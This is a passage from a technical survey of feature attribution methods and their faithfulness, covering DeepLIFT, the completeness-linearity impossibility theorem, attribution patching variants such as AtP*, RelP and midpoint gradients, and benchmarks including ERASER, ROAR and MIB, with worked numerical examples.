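Frozen ratios can also become very large. If a sigmoid's inputs are 1 and −0.99, their sum is 0.01 and the output is 0.5025. The output-to-input ratio is about 50, so the inputs get 50.25 and −49.75. If the analyst instead writes the sigmoid as 0.5 plus a remainder and freezes only the remainder's ratio, the inputs get 0.25 and −0.2475, and the constant gets 0.5. Ancona and colleagues found that relevance propagation failed to give meaningful scores on networks with sigmoid units, and suspected that such ratios were the cause. The ratio is safer for functions that pass through the origin, such as ReLU and tanh, because it then equals the unit's average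 slope between zero and its input.

DeepLIFT also depends on the formula. If a single unit computes min(*x*₁ + *x*₂, 1) at (3, 1), its input is 4 and its output is 1. The average slope is 0.25, so DeepLIFT assigns 0.75 to *x*₁ and 0.25 to *x*₂. For inputs that are never negative, an equivalent network first computes *a* = min(*x*₁, 1) and then outputs *a* + *x*₂ − ReLU(*a* + *x*₂ − 1).

At (3, 1), *a* is 1 and the ReLU's input has risen from −1 to 1, so the ReLU's average slope is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from each direct contribution leaves 0.5 for *a*, which all goes to *x*₁, and 0.5 for *x*₂. Both sets of scores are complete. Integrated gradients gives *x*₁ 0.75 and *x*₂ 0.25 for any network that computes this function.

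Sundararajan and colleagues trace the difference to the chain rule. Multiplying derivatives through any sequence of intermediate steps gives the same result, but multiplying ratios of finite changes generally doesn't. Sundararajan and colleagues add that a network with spare capacity may represent one function with several sets of weights, and that training may settle on any of them.

Removing an input has the same effect on two networks that compute the same function. If their input scores differ, at least one set of scores must therefore predict the effect of some removal incorrectly, though it may be appropriate for scores of internal parts to differ between such networks.

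### The impossibility theorem

Hand-picked functions show only that failures are possible. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that methods that are both complete and linear can't avoid them under three conditions. The user must decide between two hypotheses about the model near an input, the baseline (a point or a distribution) must lie at least partly outside that neighbourhood, and the class of models must be rich enough to combine any relevant behaviour inside the neighbourhood with different behaviour outside. Piecewise linear functions meet the last condition, and ReLU networks can represent them.

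Bilodeau and colleagues measure a decision rule by its worst case. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models for which one hypothesis is true, and its specificity is the same quantity for the other hypothesis. Ignoring the scores and choosing the first hypothesis with probability *p* gives a sensitivity of *p* and a specificity of 1 − *p*, which add up to 1. They prove that no rule based on complete and linear scores can achieve a higher sum.

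The proof relies on the fact that, when features don't interact, their scores don't depend on the shape of the model's curve between the baseline and the input. If only one feature affects the output, completeness fixes its score as the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove this for every complete method that gives zero to features the model ignores. Linearity extends it to models without interactions, *f* = *g*₁(*x*₁) + *g*₂(*x*₂) + …, by scoring each term as if it were the whole model. Each score then depends only on its term's values at the input and the baseline.

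Two models with the input at (2, 2) and a zero baseline show the consequence. Model B is simply 5*x*₁. Model A is the sum of two terms:

- The *x*₁ term rises from 0 to 10 as *x*₁ goes from 0 to 1, and is flat from there on.
- The *x*₂ term falls from 0 to −2.5 as *x*₂ goes from 0 to 1.5, then rises with a slope of 5 and passes through 0 at *x*₂ = 2.

In both models, the *x*₁ term equals 10 at the input and the *x*₂ term equals 0, and both terms equal 0 at the baseline. Integrated gradients and SHAP with this baseline therefore give 10 to *x*₁ and 0 to *x*₂ in both models. Near the input, however, only *x*₂ affects model A and only *x*₁ affects model B. Any rule based only on these scores must treat the models alike. If it selects *x*₁ as the feature that matters with probability *p*, it is right about B with probability *p* and about A with probability 1 − *p*.

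People often want to use attributions to answer this kind of question. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to finding spurious features and to recourse, or telling someone how to change a decision. If the model scored loan applications, an applicant who saw attribution scores of 10 and 0 would try to change *x*₁, but under model A small changes to *x*₁ would have no effect.

### What the theorem leaves open

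This theorem concerns what users can infer from attribution scores that satisfy its two requirements. Integrated gradients satisfy both, so Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an input's score predicts the effect of returning that input alone to its baseline. In models A and B, the score of 10 correctly predicts how much the output falls when *x*₁ returns to zero. But when inputs interact, as in the saturation and product examples, a single input's score can fail to predict this change.

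Methods that aren't complete also fall outside the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues identify cases where plain gradients succeed, and the example above is one. Its gradients are (0, 5) for model A and (5, 0) for model B, so they distinguish the two models. Closed-form attribution with frozen ReLU gates does equally well, because it gives the same scores as gradient times input and assigns the rest of the output to the biases. Crediting biases separately can therefore show local behaviour that a complete attribution misses.

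Bilodeau and colleagues also leave open whether a similar theorem holds for conditional SHAP, which replaces missing features with values that fit the ones still present. Conditional SHAP can credit an input that the model never uses, as in the example of two inputs that are always equal, and this violates the linearity assumption.

### How simple must the model be?

The strongest assumption is that the class of models is rich, because a trained network may behave much better than the worst member of its class. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study how much this assumption matters. They consider all the functions that a user thinks possible and that give the observed prediction at the input. They call an explanation informative if it rules out enough of these functions that, on a random sample of other points, the rest can no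 longer produce every pattern of predictions that was possible before.

By this standard, even gradients are uninformative if the model can be any differentiable function. For any finite sample of other points, one can bend the function in a tiny region around the input to give it any gradient there, without changing its value at the sampled points. This is true even of functions that stay within a small distance of a straight line, where the gradient then describes the bend at the input rather than the line's slope.

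This is consistent with the success of gradients on models A and B. A gradient gives the exact slope at the input, but the slope may be different right next to it. Limiting how steep the function can be doesn't help, since the slope can still change abruptly. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative when there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change.

If the gradient at the input is 2 and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, a step of 1 raises the output by between 1.5 and 2.5. If the gradient can change by up to 10 per unit, the same step could change the output by anything from −3 to +7, so the gradient at the input no longer determines whether the output rises or falls.

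They find a similar threshold for SHAP on decision trees, which is informative when tree depth is limited and uninformative when it isn't. SHAP remains uninformative for trees of unlimited depth even if each feature has its own tree and the model adds up the results. SHAP seems to work best in this case, because each score equals the value of that feature's term minus that term's average. But as in models A and B, the value of a term at one point doesn't determine the rest of its curve.

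Any trained network has a finite size, so it belongs to some restricted class and the negative results don't directly apply to it. The positive results are also modest. An explanation counts as "informative" if it rules out some pattern of predictions with more than zero probability, so it can qualify and still be nearly useless. Günther and colleagues suggest publishing explanations together with information about the model's stability, since predicting from a gradient requires a bound on curvature.

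The similarly named theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a different cause, which is strong correlation between features. Equally good models may then rely on different features. If one model relies more on the first of two correlated features and another relies more on the second, a ranking that is faithful to each model must change between them, so it can't be stable. A stable ranking has to leave the two features tied. This problem would remain even if a method described each model perfectly.

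### Choosing the question first

The direct queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend can be simple. To check whether raising a feature ever lowers the output near an input, one can raise the feature at random nearby points and compare the outputs before and after. If the output falls at 5% of such points, the probability that 100 random queries all miss them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But each new question needs new queries, whereas one set of scores seems to cover many questions.

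Taimeskhanov and Garreau drop completeness in response to the limits of the axioms, so the theorem no longer applies, but the ambiguity can remain. One version of their framework scores a feature by averaging the model's output over the other features. If the model depends only on that feature, the score is just the output at the input, which is the same whether the curve is rising or falling there.

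A more direct approach is to fit the scores to the intervention effects they should predict. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) does this with COAR (component attribution via regression), which ablates many random subsets of components, records the output each time, and uses linear regression to find the scores that best predict these outputs.

The fits below apply the same regression procedure to the saturation and product examples, using all four combinations of present and absent inputs equally often.

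| Inputs present | Saturation: actual | Saturation: fitted | Product: actual | Product: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.25 | 6 | 4.5 |
| One | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −1.5 |

The fitted scores are 0.5 each for saturation and 3 each for the product, the same as integrated gradients. These scores minimize the squared error on these interventions, but every prediction is still wrong because the sum of two scores can't represent an interaction. The squared error that remains after fitting does at least measure how far off the predictions are.

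The scores also depend on which subsets the experimenter removes. If the regression data include no case with both inputs removed, the regression gives 0 and 0 for saturation and 6 and 6 for the product, the same scores as single-input ablation. These scores exactly predict the output when one input is removed. When both are removed, they predict 1 for saturation and −6 for the product, but the true output is 0 in each case.

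Arora and colleagues address the theorem in their paper on Matryoshka attribution, which learns scores that rank components. At each training step, the method picks a random number *k* and gives every component a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to *k*. It uses these weights to blend each component's value with its value on another input, then adjusts the scores to keep the output close to the original. Over many steps, the components that best preserve the output at every *k* come to rank highest.

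One of the two reasons they give for why the theorem doesn't apply is that only the order of the scores matters, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing, and the scores need not be complete. This reason alone would not be enough. A ranking based on integrated gradients also ignores added constants, but it contains less information than the full scores, so the theorem still limits what anyone can infer from it.

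The other reason, which Arora and colleagues consider much more important, is that their method optimises the task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues had asked. They show that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores equal a weighted form of integrated gradients plus a constant. The ranking can reflect how components behave together only after further training steps.

Even a ranking fitted to the right task doesn't show how the inputs combine. In both the saturation and product examples, the two inputs are interchangeable, so they should rank equally. But when only one input is kept, the output is 1 under saturation and 0 for the product. An analyst can see this difference by plotting the output against the number of inputs kept.

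## Which attribution scores match interventions in large models?

Large language models have too many components to patch one at a time. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore want scores they can compute in a few passes through the model, and they check these scores against exact patching where that is feasible.

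Many of these checks report the Pearson correlation between estimated and measured effects, which measures how closely the two follow a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 for no linear relationship. It ignores scale, so estimates that were all exactly ten times too small would still get 1. A few very large effects can also dominate it.

### The first test of edge attribution patching

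In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared edge attribution patching with exact patching in a small transformer that completes documentation for Python functions. The attribution estimates explained 27% of the variation in the effects measured by exact patching (Pearson r = 0.52).

The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which is not evidence that the estimates were uniformly too large, although Syed and colleagues inferred from it that they were about twice as large as the true effects. The slope of an ordinary least-squares line equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation was 0.52, so the ratio was about 1.02, and the estimates and the measured effects had almost the same spread. Scatter alone would produce a slope this low.

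Even so, the method recovered known circuits better overall than a slower search based on exact patching. Finding a circuit only requires telling large effects from small ones, which is easier than predicting their size.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that had large effects but low attribution-patching scores. They found two causes of these low scores in Pythia language models and corrected for both in a method called AtP\*.

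One cause is saturated attention, where the softmax is too flat for the gradient to register a changed query or key. AtP\* computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them. For a query, the estimate is

Σ (new attention weight − old attention weight) × ∂*L*/∂(attention weight)

where the sum runs over the positions the query can attend to. In the earlier attention example, this gives the true drop of 0.964 instead of 0.141. The correction for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

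The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises a logit by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.8 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by only 4%, the estimate is 5 − 4.992 = 0.008, or 1/25 of the true effect.

AtP\* handles this with a step called GradDrop. It recomputes every estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and combines the results:

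score = (1 / (*L* − 1)) × Σ |estimate with one layer blocked|

where *L* is now the number of layers. If the model in the example has ten layers, blocking the later layer gives 5, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.008. The score is 0.56, which is too high, but the component no longer goes unnoticed. Overestimates do little harm in this setting because the researchers patch the top-ranked components exactly afterwards.

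GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three neurons in Pythia-12B. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as the cancellation account predicts. The third had no direct effect, so its low score needs another explanation, such as cancellation between indirect paths.

Kramár and colleagues judged each method by how many forward passes, including those used for exact checks, it needed to find the components with the largest true effects. They used models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching beat all the alternatives tested, which patched components in random order, in random subsets or in blocks. AtP\* found components that plain attribution patching had missed. On a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, most of the improvement for attention components came from the attention correction. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many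 prompts, because cancellation depends on the exact prompt.

The AtP\* paper also proposes a check for components that the method still misses. The analyst patches random subsets of the low-ranked components and, for each component, compares the average effect of subsets that include it with that of subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest missed effect. The check assumes that effects roughly add up, so strong interactions between components could make the result wrong.

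### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) multiplies the change in a component's activation by a relevance-propagation coefficient instead of a gradient. In their tests, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues froze the normalisation scales and activation gates but not the attention weights. They also applied the half rule in models that multiply two signals.

The comparison used 100 pairs of IOI prompts in which the two people swap roles, and the metric was the difference between the two names' logits. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each method's estimates and the results of exact activation patching.

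| Model | MLP outputs: attribution patching | MLP outputs: RelP | Attention outputs: attribution patching | Attention outputs: RelP | Residual stream: attribution patching | Residual stream: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
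| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP had a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons, with the largest gap for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. For attention outputs, the two methods were within about 0.03 of each other in six of the eight models, and attribution patching was slightly better in GPT-2 Small. The gap was also small for MLP outputs in Gemma2-2B.

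Neither method worked well on Qwen2-7B, the largest model. RelP's best correlation there was 0.622, which leaves about 60% of the variation unexplained. The smaller Qwen2 model gave correlations above 0.92 with the same rules, so the model family alone doesn't explain the weak result. Model size might be the cause, but one model is too few to tell.

Freezing the normalisation helps here, but in the earlier example of two equal halves it gave each half credit even though removing either had no effect. The results may differ because removing a part shortens the residual stream, whereas swapping two names may change its direction more than its length.

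Suppose patching turns the stream from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output is the first coordinate divided by the stream's length. The output falls from 1 to 0, and freezing the length gives the correct estimate of −1. The ordinary gradient at (1, 0) is zero in both coordinates, because lengthening the stream doesn't change the output and turning it has no first-order effect. Attribution patching therefore predicts no change.

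Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also compared RelP with integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, such as choosing "has" or "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". They scored features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. They kept the features that scored above a threshold, replaced the rest with their average values, and measured how much of the original performance remained on 100 held-out examples.

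RelP did about as well as ten-step integrated gradients but needed only one backward pass. It did better when the researchers scored neurons instead of features, and when they removed the autoencoders' error terms for the attention and MLP layers. With either method, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. This experiment tests whether the scores select a good set of components, so it doesn't show how closely each score matches the effect of patching that component alone.

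### Direction and importance

A score can predict which components matter without predicting whether they raise or lower the output. Suppose four features have effects of 3, 1, −1 and −3. The table shows the rank correlations between these effects and two sets of scores. The importance correlation uses absolute values, and the direction correlation uses signed values.

| Scores | Importance | Direction |
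|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 1, 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, 3, −3, −1 | −1 | 0.6 |

The first set ranks the sizes perfectly but has every sign wrong. The second has every sign right but ranks the sizes in reverse.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, published in October 2026, reports both correlations for features in GPT-2 Small. The researchers trained two classifiers, called probes, to recognise positive film reviews from sparse-autoencoder features at layer 7. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. They scored 116 features by their contribution to each probe's output. They then increased each feature at the last token of the review and measured the change in the language model's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". Bold marks correlations that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

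| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | **0.410** |
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input | **0.256** | −0.054 |
| Neural network | SHAP | **0.279** | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | **0.278** | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Neural network | Size of the feature's weights | −0.011 | (no sign) |

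The linear probe's own weights predicted direction, while SHAP and integrated gradients predicted importance. The formula for the linear case suggests why. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input all reduce to

weight × (average activation on the scored reviews − average activation on the reference reviews)

Both sets of reviews were random samples from the same dataset, so the difference between their average activations is mostly chance, and the sign of a feature's score is close to random. For example, a feature with a weight of 2 and average activations of 0.9 and 1.0 has a score of 2 × (0.9 − 1.0) = −0.2, even though increasing the feature raises the probe's output.

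Its size can still be informative, because features with strong, variable activations tend to have larger differences by chance, and the researchers also increased strongly activating features by more. The weight, by contrast, is the probe's slope, so it describes the effect of an increase. The earlier investment example has the same distinction between an amount's contribution and the effect of an extra dollar.

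These correlations are all modest, partly because the scores explain the probe while the measured effects come from the language model. Even a perfect explanation of the probe would fail to predict those effects if the language model used the features differently. When the researchers repeated the test on smaller samples, using ten random draws of 20 features, the average correlations were similar, but no individual result survived correction across all the draws.

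Scores for single reviews matched the direction of feature effects better than scores averaged over the dataset. With the linear probe, among the features active in a review, SHAP scores for that review had an average correlation of 0.14 with the signed effects of removing features from the language model, compared with −0.31 for the averaged SHAP scores. The averaged scores did at least as well on importance.

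The researchers also edited sentences and tried to identify the features whose activations had changed. When they added a clause with a sentiment word to a neutral sentence, SHAP separated these features from others with an AUROC of 0.792. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.520, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

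### Two robot-control models

The same attribution method can succeed on one model and fail on another built for the same purpose. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested attribution patching on GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which control robots from camera images and written instructions.

They sampled 10,000 time steps from recorded demonstrations and altered the instructions. The changes ranged from replacing a word with a synonym to reversing a direction or deleting the whole instruction. They then patched attention outputs in the part of each model that generates movements, and measured how much the error in the predicted movement changed.

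| Model | Pearson correlation with exact patching | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

Attribution patching made some of its worst errors in π0.5 on instructions with reversed directions, such as "left" for "right". In four layers, it predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were negative and dozens of times larger, between about −0.05 and −0.35. Excluding these instructions raised the Spearman correlation to 0.251, which was still not statistically significant, and hardly changed the Pearson correlation.

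Wulff and Cangelosi attribute the errors to nonlinear effects that build up over later layers, but they didn't test this. The movement module in π0.5 shares its attention with the vision-language part of the model, whereas the one in GR00T reads from that part through separate attention layers. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. Wulff and Cangelosi ran exact patching only on layers they chose using the attribution scores, so they may have missed other layers whose effects the scores underestimated.

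### Gradients at the midpoint

Attribution patching takes its gradient at one end of the change whose effect it estimates. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, November 2026) showed that a gradient taken in the middle of the change is usually better for patching a whole residual-stream vector.

Let *g*(*t*) be the output when the vector has moved a fraction *t* of the way from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The effect of patching is *g*(1) − *g*(0), which is the integral of the slope *g*′(*t*). Attribution patching uses *g*′(0). If the test set contains every pair of prompts in both orders, its average estimate for the final vector is

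(*g*′(0) + *g*′(1)) / 2

This is the trapezoid rule for approximating an integral. The midpoint rule uses *g*′(½) instead. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, to leading order, the midpoint rule's error is half as large as the trapezoid rule's and has the opposite sign.

For example, if *g*(*t*) = *t*³ and *t* goes from 0 to 1, the true effect is 1 and the slope is 3*t*². The average of the slopes at the two ends is (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5, which is 0.5 too high. The slope at the midpoint is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, which is 0.25 too low.

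The test used the last vector before the output, where patching has exactly the same effect as switching the whole prompt. Midpoint gradients had a median error between 0.05% and 3.8% in each of 13 models, which ranged from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. On test sets with both orders, the errors of the two rules had opposite signs in 880 of 882 cases.

These counts exclude Gemma-2-9B because it passes its logits through a function that flattens large values. Removing that function reduced its median error from 6.1% to 3.3%.

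Only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow the last vector, so there is little nonlinearity to make the approximation inaccurate. Results from inside the network are more informative. In six models with up to a billion parameters, the midpoint estimate was typically 1–3% above the measured effect. It was closer than the ordinary estimate at 79–86% of the locations tested.

These figures are for effects averaged over many pairs of prompts, so errors on individual prompts may partly cancel. The midpoint can also be a bad choice for a single attention head. In the earlier example, the estimate from the slope at the midpoint was about twice the true drop.

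The method also doesn't save compute when the aim is to patch whole vectors, because each location needs its own forward and backward pass from the midpoint, whereas exact patching needs only a forward pass. It could save compute when an analyst wants to score many directions within one vector, since a single gradient covers them all. Measured effects were within a few percent of the estimates for directions not trained to change the output, but were typically 5–19% larger than estimated for directions trained to have a large effect.

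### Patterns and gaps

The model and the type of component affect the accuracy of attribution scores as much as the method does. On the IOI task alone, the correlation between attribution patching and exact patching ranged from 0.006 to 0.981. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence about another, and an analyst should check some components with exact patching in the model being studied. The sample should include low-ranked components, because checking only the top-ranked ones can't reveal important components that were scored too low.

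AtP\*, RelP and midpoint gradients improve on a gradient taken at the starting point by handling the nonlinearity differently. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights, RelP holds scales and gates fixed, and midpoint gradients change the point where the gradient is taken. It isn't clear which correction helps most, or whether they would work better together. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with plain attribution patching but not with AtP\*, and Kramár and colleagues reported how much compute the search took instead of correlations.

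The tests are also narrow. All of RelP's correlations come from the IOI task, and most of the studies measure effects by patching between two related prompts. Scores that match the effects of patching may not match those of zero or mean ablation, as *FlyHack* found when it tested scores against replacements they were not designed for.

Scores computed from weights alone have had the fewest direct tests. The probe weights that predicted direction come from a classifier trained on GPT-2's features, so that result doesn't test GPT-2's own weights. Ahmad and colleagues tested a weight statistic on language models, but only for units that respond to one or two core neurons. Arora and colleagues compared all the virtual weights with measured effects in a toy network. Neither study made that full comparison in a large language model.

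## Which benchmarks test faithfulness, and what do they reward?

The tests in the previous section compared each component's score with the measured effect of changing that component. Most benchmarks instead use the scores only to rank parts of an input or model, then measure how the model behaves without the top-ranked parts or with only those parts. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. One reason is that a benchmark can reward things other than faithfulness.

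### Removing inputs

The earlier tests of state-space models used deletion and insertion curves, which show how a model's output changes as an experimenter removes features from the input, or adds them to a blank one, starting with the highest-ranked. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly under deletion and rises quickly under insertion, so the area under each curve serves as a score.

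ERASER, a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, applies the same idea to text. It measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as the DePass team did, but keeps the sign of each change, so a deletion that makes the answer more likely lowers comprehensiveness.

If the answer's probability is 0.9 with the full text, 0.3 without the top-ranked words and 0.85 with those words alone, comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05. ERASER also includes passages that people marked as evidence. An explanation that agrees with those passages is plausible, but the model may have relied on other words.

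All these measures have the validity problem. If the model was not trained on incomplete inputs, a ranking whose deletions produce stranger inputs can get a better deletion score.

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 to avoid this. They removed the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained a new model on the altered images and measured the loss of accuracy. Missing pixels are normal for the new model, but it may use information that the original model ignored. In the earlier example of a model *f* = *x*₁ whose two inputs are always equal, a retrained model could use *x*₂ and lose no accuracy when *x*₁ is missing. ROAR would then penalise the correct attribution. If a method removes exactly the pixels that make up a bird, the new model can also learn to recognise the bird from the outline of the missing region.

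ROAR also needs a new training run for every method and every share of pixels removed. ROAD (remove and debias), which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, needs no retraining, which can cut compute by up to 99%. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removal harder to detect. The result still depends on whether the model responds to the filled-in images as it would to natural ones.

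### Networks with a known answer

An experimenter who knows which features a network uses can test an attribution method without removing any features. Designing the data is not enough to establish which features the network uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An attribution method that correctly ignored the centre would have failed a test based on the design of the data.

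Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights by hand as well. Their main network identifies which of several colours covers the most pixels in an image. For each target colour, three groups of neurons check whether a pixel's red, green and blue values match exactly, and each outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The network adds the three outputs, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU, so the result is 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matches, so every pixel in a coloured patch matters, and pixels of the same colour matter equally. One version has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, comparable in size to a small trained image classifier.

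The paper scores each attribution map with soft versions of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the total attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall is the attribution on relevant pixels divided by the number of such pixels, after scaling the scores to lie between −1 and 1. If three pixels have scores of 1, 0.2 and 0.4, and only the first two are relevant, precision is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75 and recall is 1.2/2 = 0.6. These formulas use absolute values, so they can miss sign errors. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, correctly highlighted the coloured patches but gave positive scores to some pixels and negative scores to similar pixels beside them. Testing positive and negative scores separately can catch this.

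The network can also simulate a trained model's unpredictable response to unfamiliar data. Extra channels, randomly connected to the counting layers, switch on for any colour that is neither a target nor the background. "Removing" a pixel by painting it an unfamiliar colour therefore changes the count arbitrarily. Zhang and colleagues conclude from such simulations that ordinary removal tests are unreliable. They consider a method that fails on the designed network suspect elsewhere too, but caution that passing doesn't guarantee that a method is faithful on trained networks.

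Two projects plant known circuits in transformers. Tracr, from Google DeepMind, compiles a short program into transformer weights, so its users know what each component does. Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works well on them may still do poorly with superposition. InterpBench trains small transformers to follow a chosen circuit, which gives more realistic weights. The usual score is the AUROC for separating edges in the planted circuit from the rest.

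### Randomising the weights

A negative control checks that a method gives a different answer when there is nothing to explain. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) randomized the weights of trained image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output. This should change any map that explains what the model learned. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that passes only positive signals backwards, still produced nearly the same maps, which looked like the output of an edge detector, a tool that needs no trained model.

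Passing this check is only weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that used the weights to seed a random number generator would pass, since new weights would give new scores. Failure can also be partly due to how the experimenter compares the maps. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the same image before and after randomisation, so the two maps can look alike even if the gradients are unrelated.

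### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025. One of its two tracks tests how well methods find circuits in trained language models. It includes only task-model pairs where the model answers at least 75% of prompts correctly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the tasks and data.

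| Task | What the model must do | Models | Private test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Supply the recipient's name | GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | Llama | 1,000 for each operation |
| Multiple choice | Pick the letter for a colour stated in the question | Qwen, Gemma, Llama | 50 |
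| ARC, easy | Answer school science questions | Gemma, Llama | 1,188 |
| ARC, challenge | Answer harder science questions | Llama | 586 |

There are 12 combinations, counting addition and subtraction separately. Entrants upload scores or circuits, and the organisers test them on private prompts.

Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual partner with a different answer. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model in turn, and gives everything else the values it takes on the partner prompt. For each circuit it measures *m*, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the partner's answer, and computes

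faithfulness = (*m* of the circuit − *m* with everything replaced) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with everything replaced)

If *m* is 4 for the full model, −4 with everything replaced and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75.

Two measures summarise the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Arad and colleagues suggest CPR for finding components that help the model perform well and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task.

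Consider three rankings. The first has a faithfulness of 0 up to 0.5% of the model and 1 from 1% onwards. The second stays at 0 up to 5%, then has a faithfulness of 2 at 10%, 20% and 50%. The third is a random order, which stays at 0 up to 50%. All three reach 1 when the circuit is the whole model. Joining the measured points with straight lines, the second ranking's CPR is

0.05 × (0 + 2)/2 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × (2 + 1)/2 = 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.6

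The same arithmetic gives the other values. CMD uses each point's distance from 1.

| Ranking | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Small faithful circuit | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Late overshoot | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The ranking that overshoots the full model scores better on CPR than the one that matches it almost from the start, but it scores no better than a random ranking on CMD.

Faithfulness can exceed 1 because models contain components that make the correct answer less likely. Suppose *m* is 0 when every component is replaced, helpful components add 6, and harmful ones subtract 4. The full model reaches 2, but a circuit with only the helpful components reaches 6, so its faithfulness is 6/2 = 3.

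### The leaderboard

In the 2025 shared task, three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. Mondorf and colleagues had the strongest CPR results, which they got by averaging the scores from three versions of edge attribution patching and a learned mask. On IOI in GPT-2, this average reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG alone. Nikankin and colleagues did especially well on CMD. They discarded edges whose scores were positive on some samples of prompts and negative on others.

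The same results include exact patching of one edge at a time for three combinations of model and task. Exact patching scored higher than EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2, with a CPR of 2.30, but lower on the two Qwen tasks (1.21 against 1.63, and 0.85 against 1.16). A gradient estimate can therefore outscore the exact single-edge effects that many researchers treat as ground truth.

The methods also rank differently on planted circuits. On InterpBench, EAP-IG scored 0.71, slightly below ordinary edge attribution patching at 0.73, and a random order scored 0.44. In the trained models, EAP-IG had the higher CPR in every combination that Arad and colleagues report.

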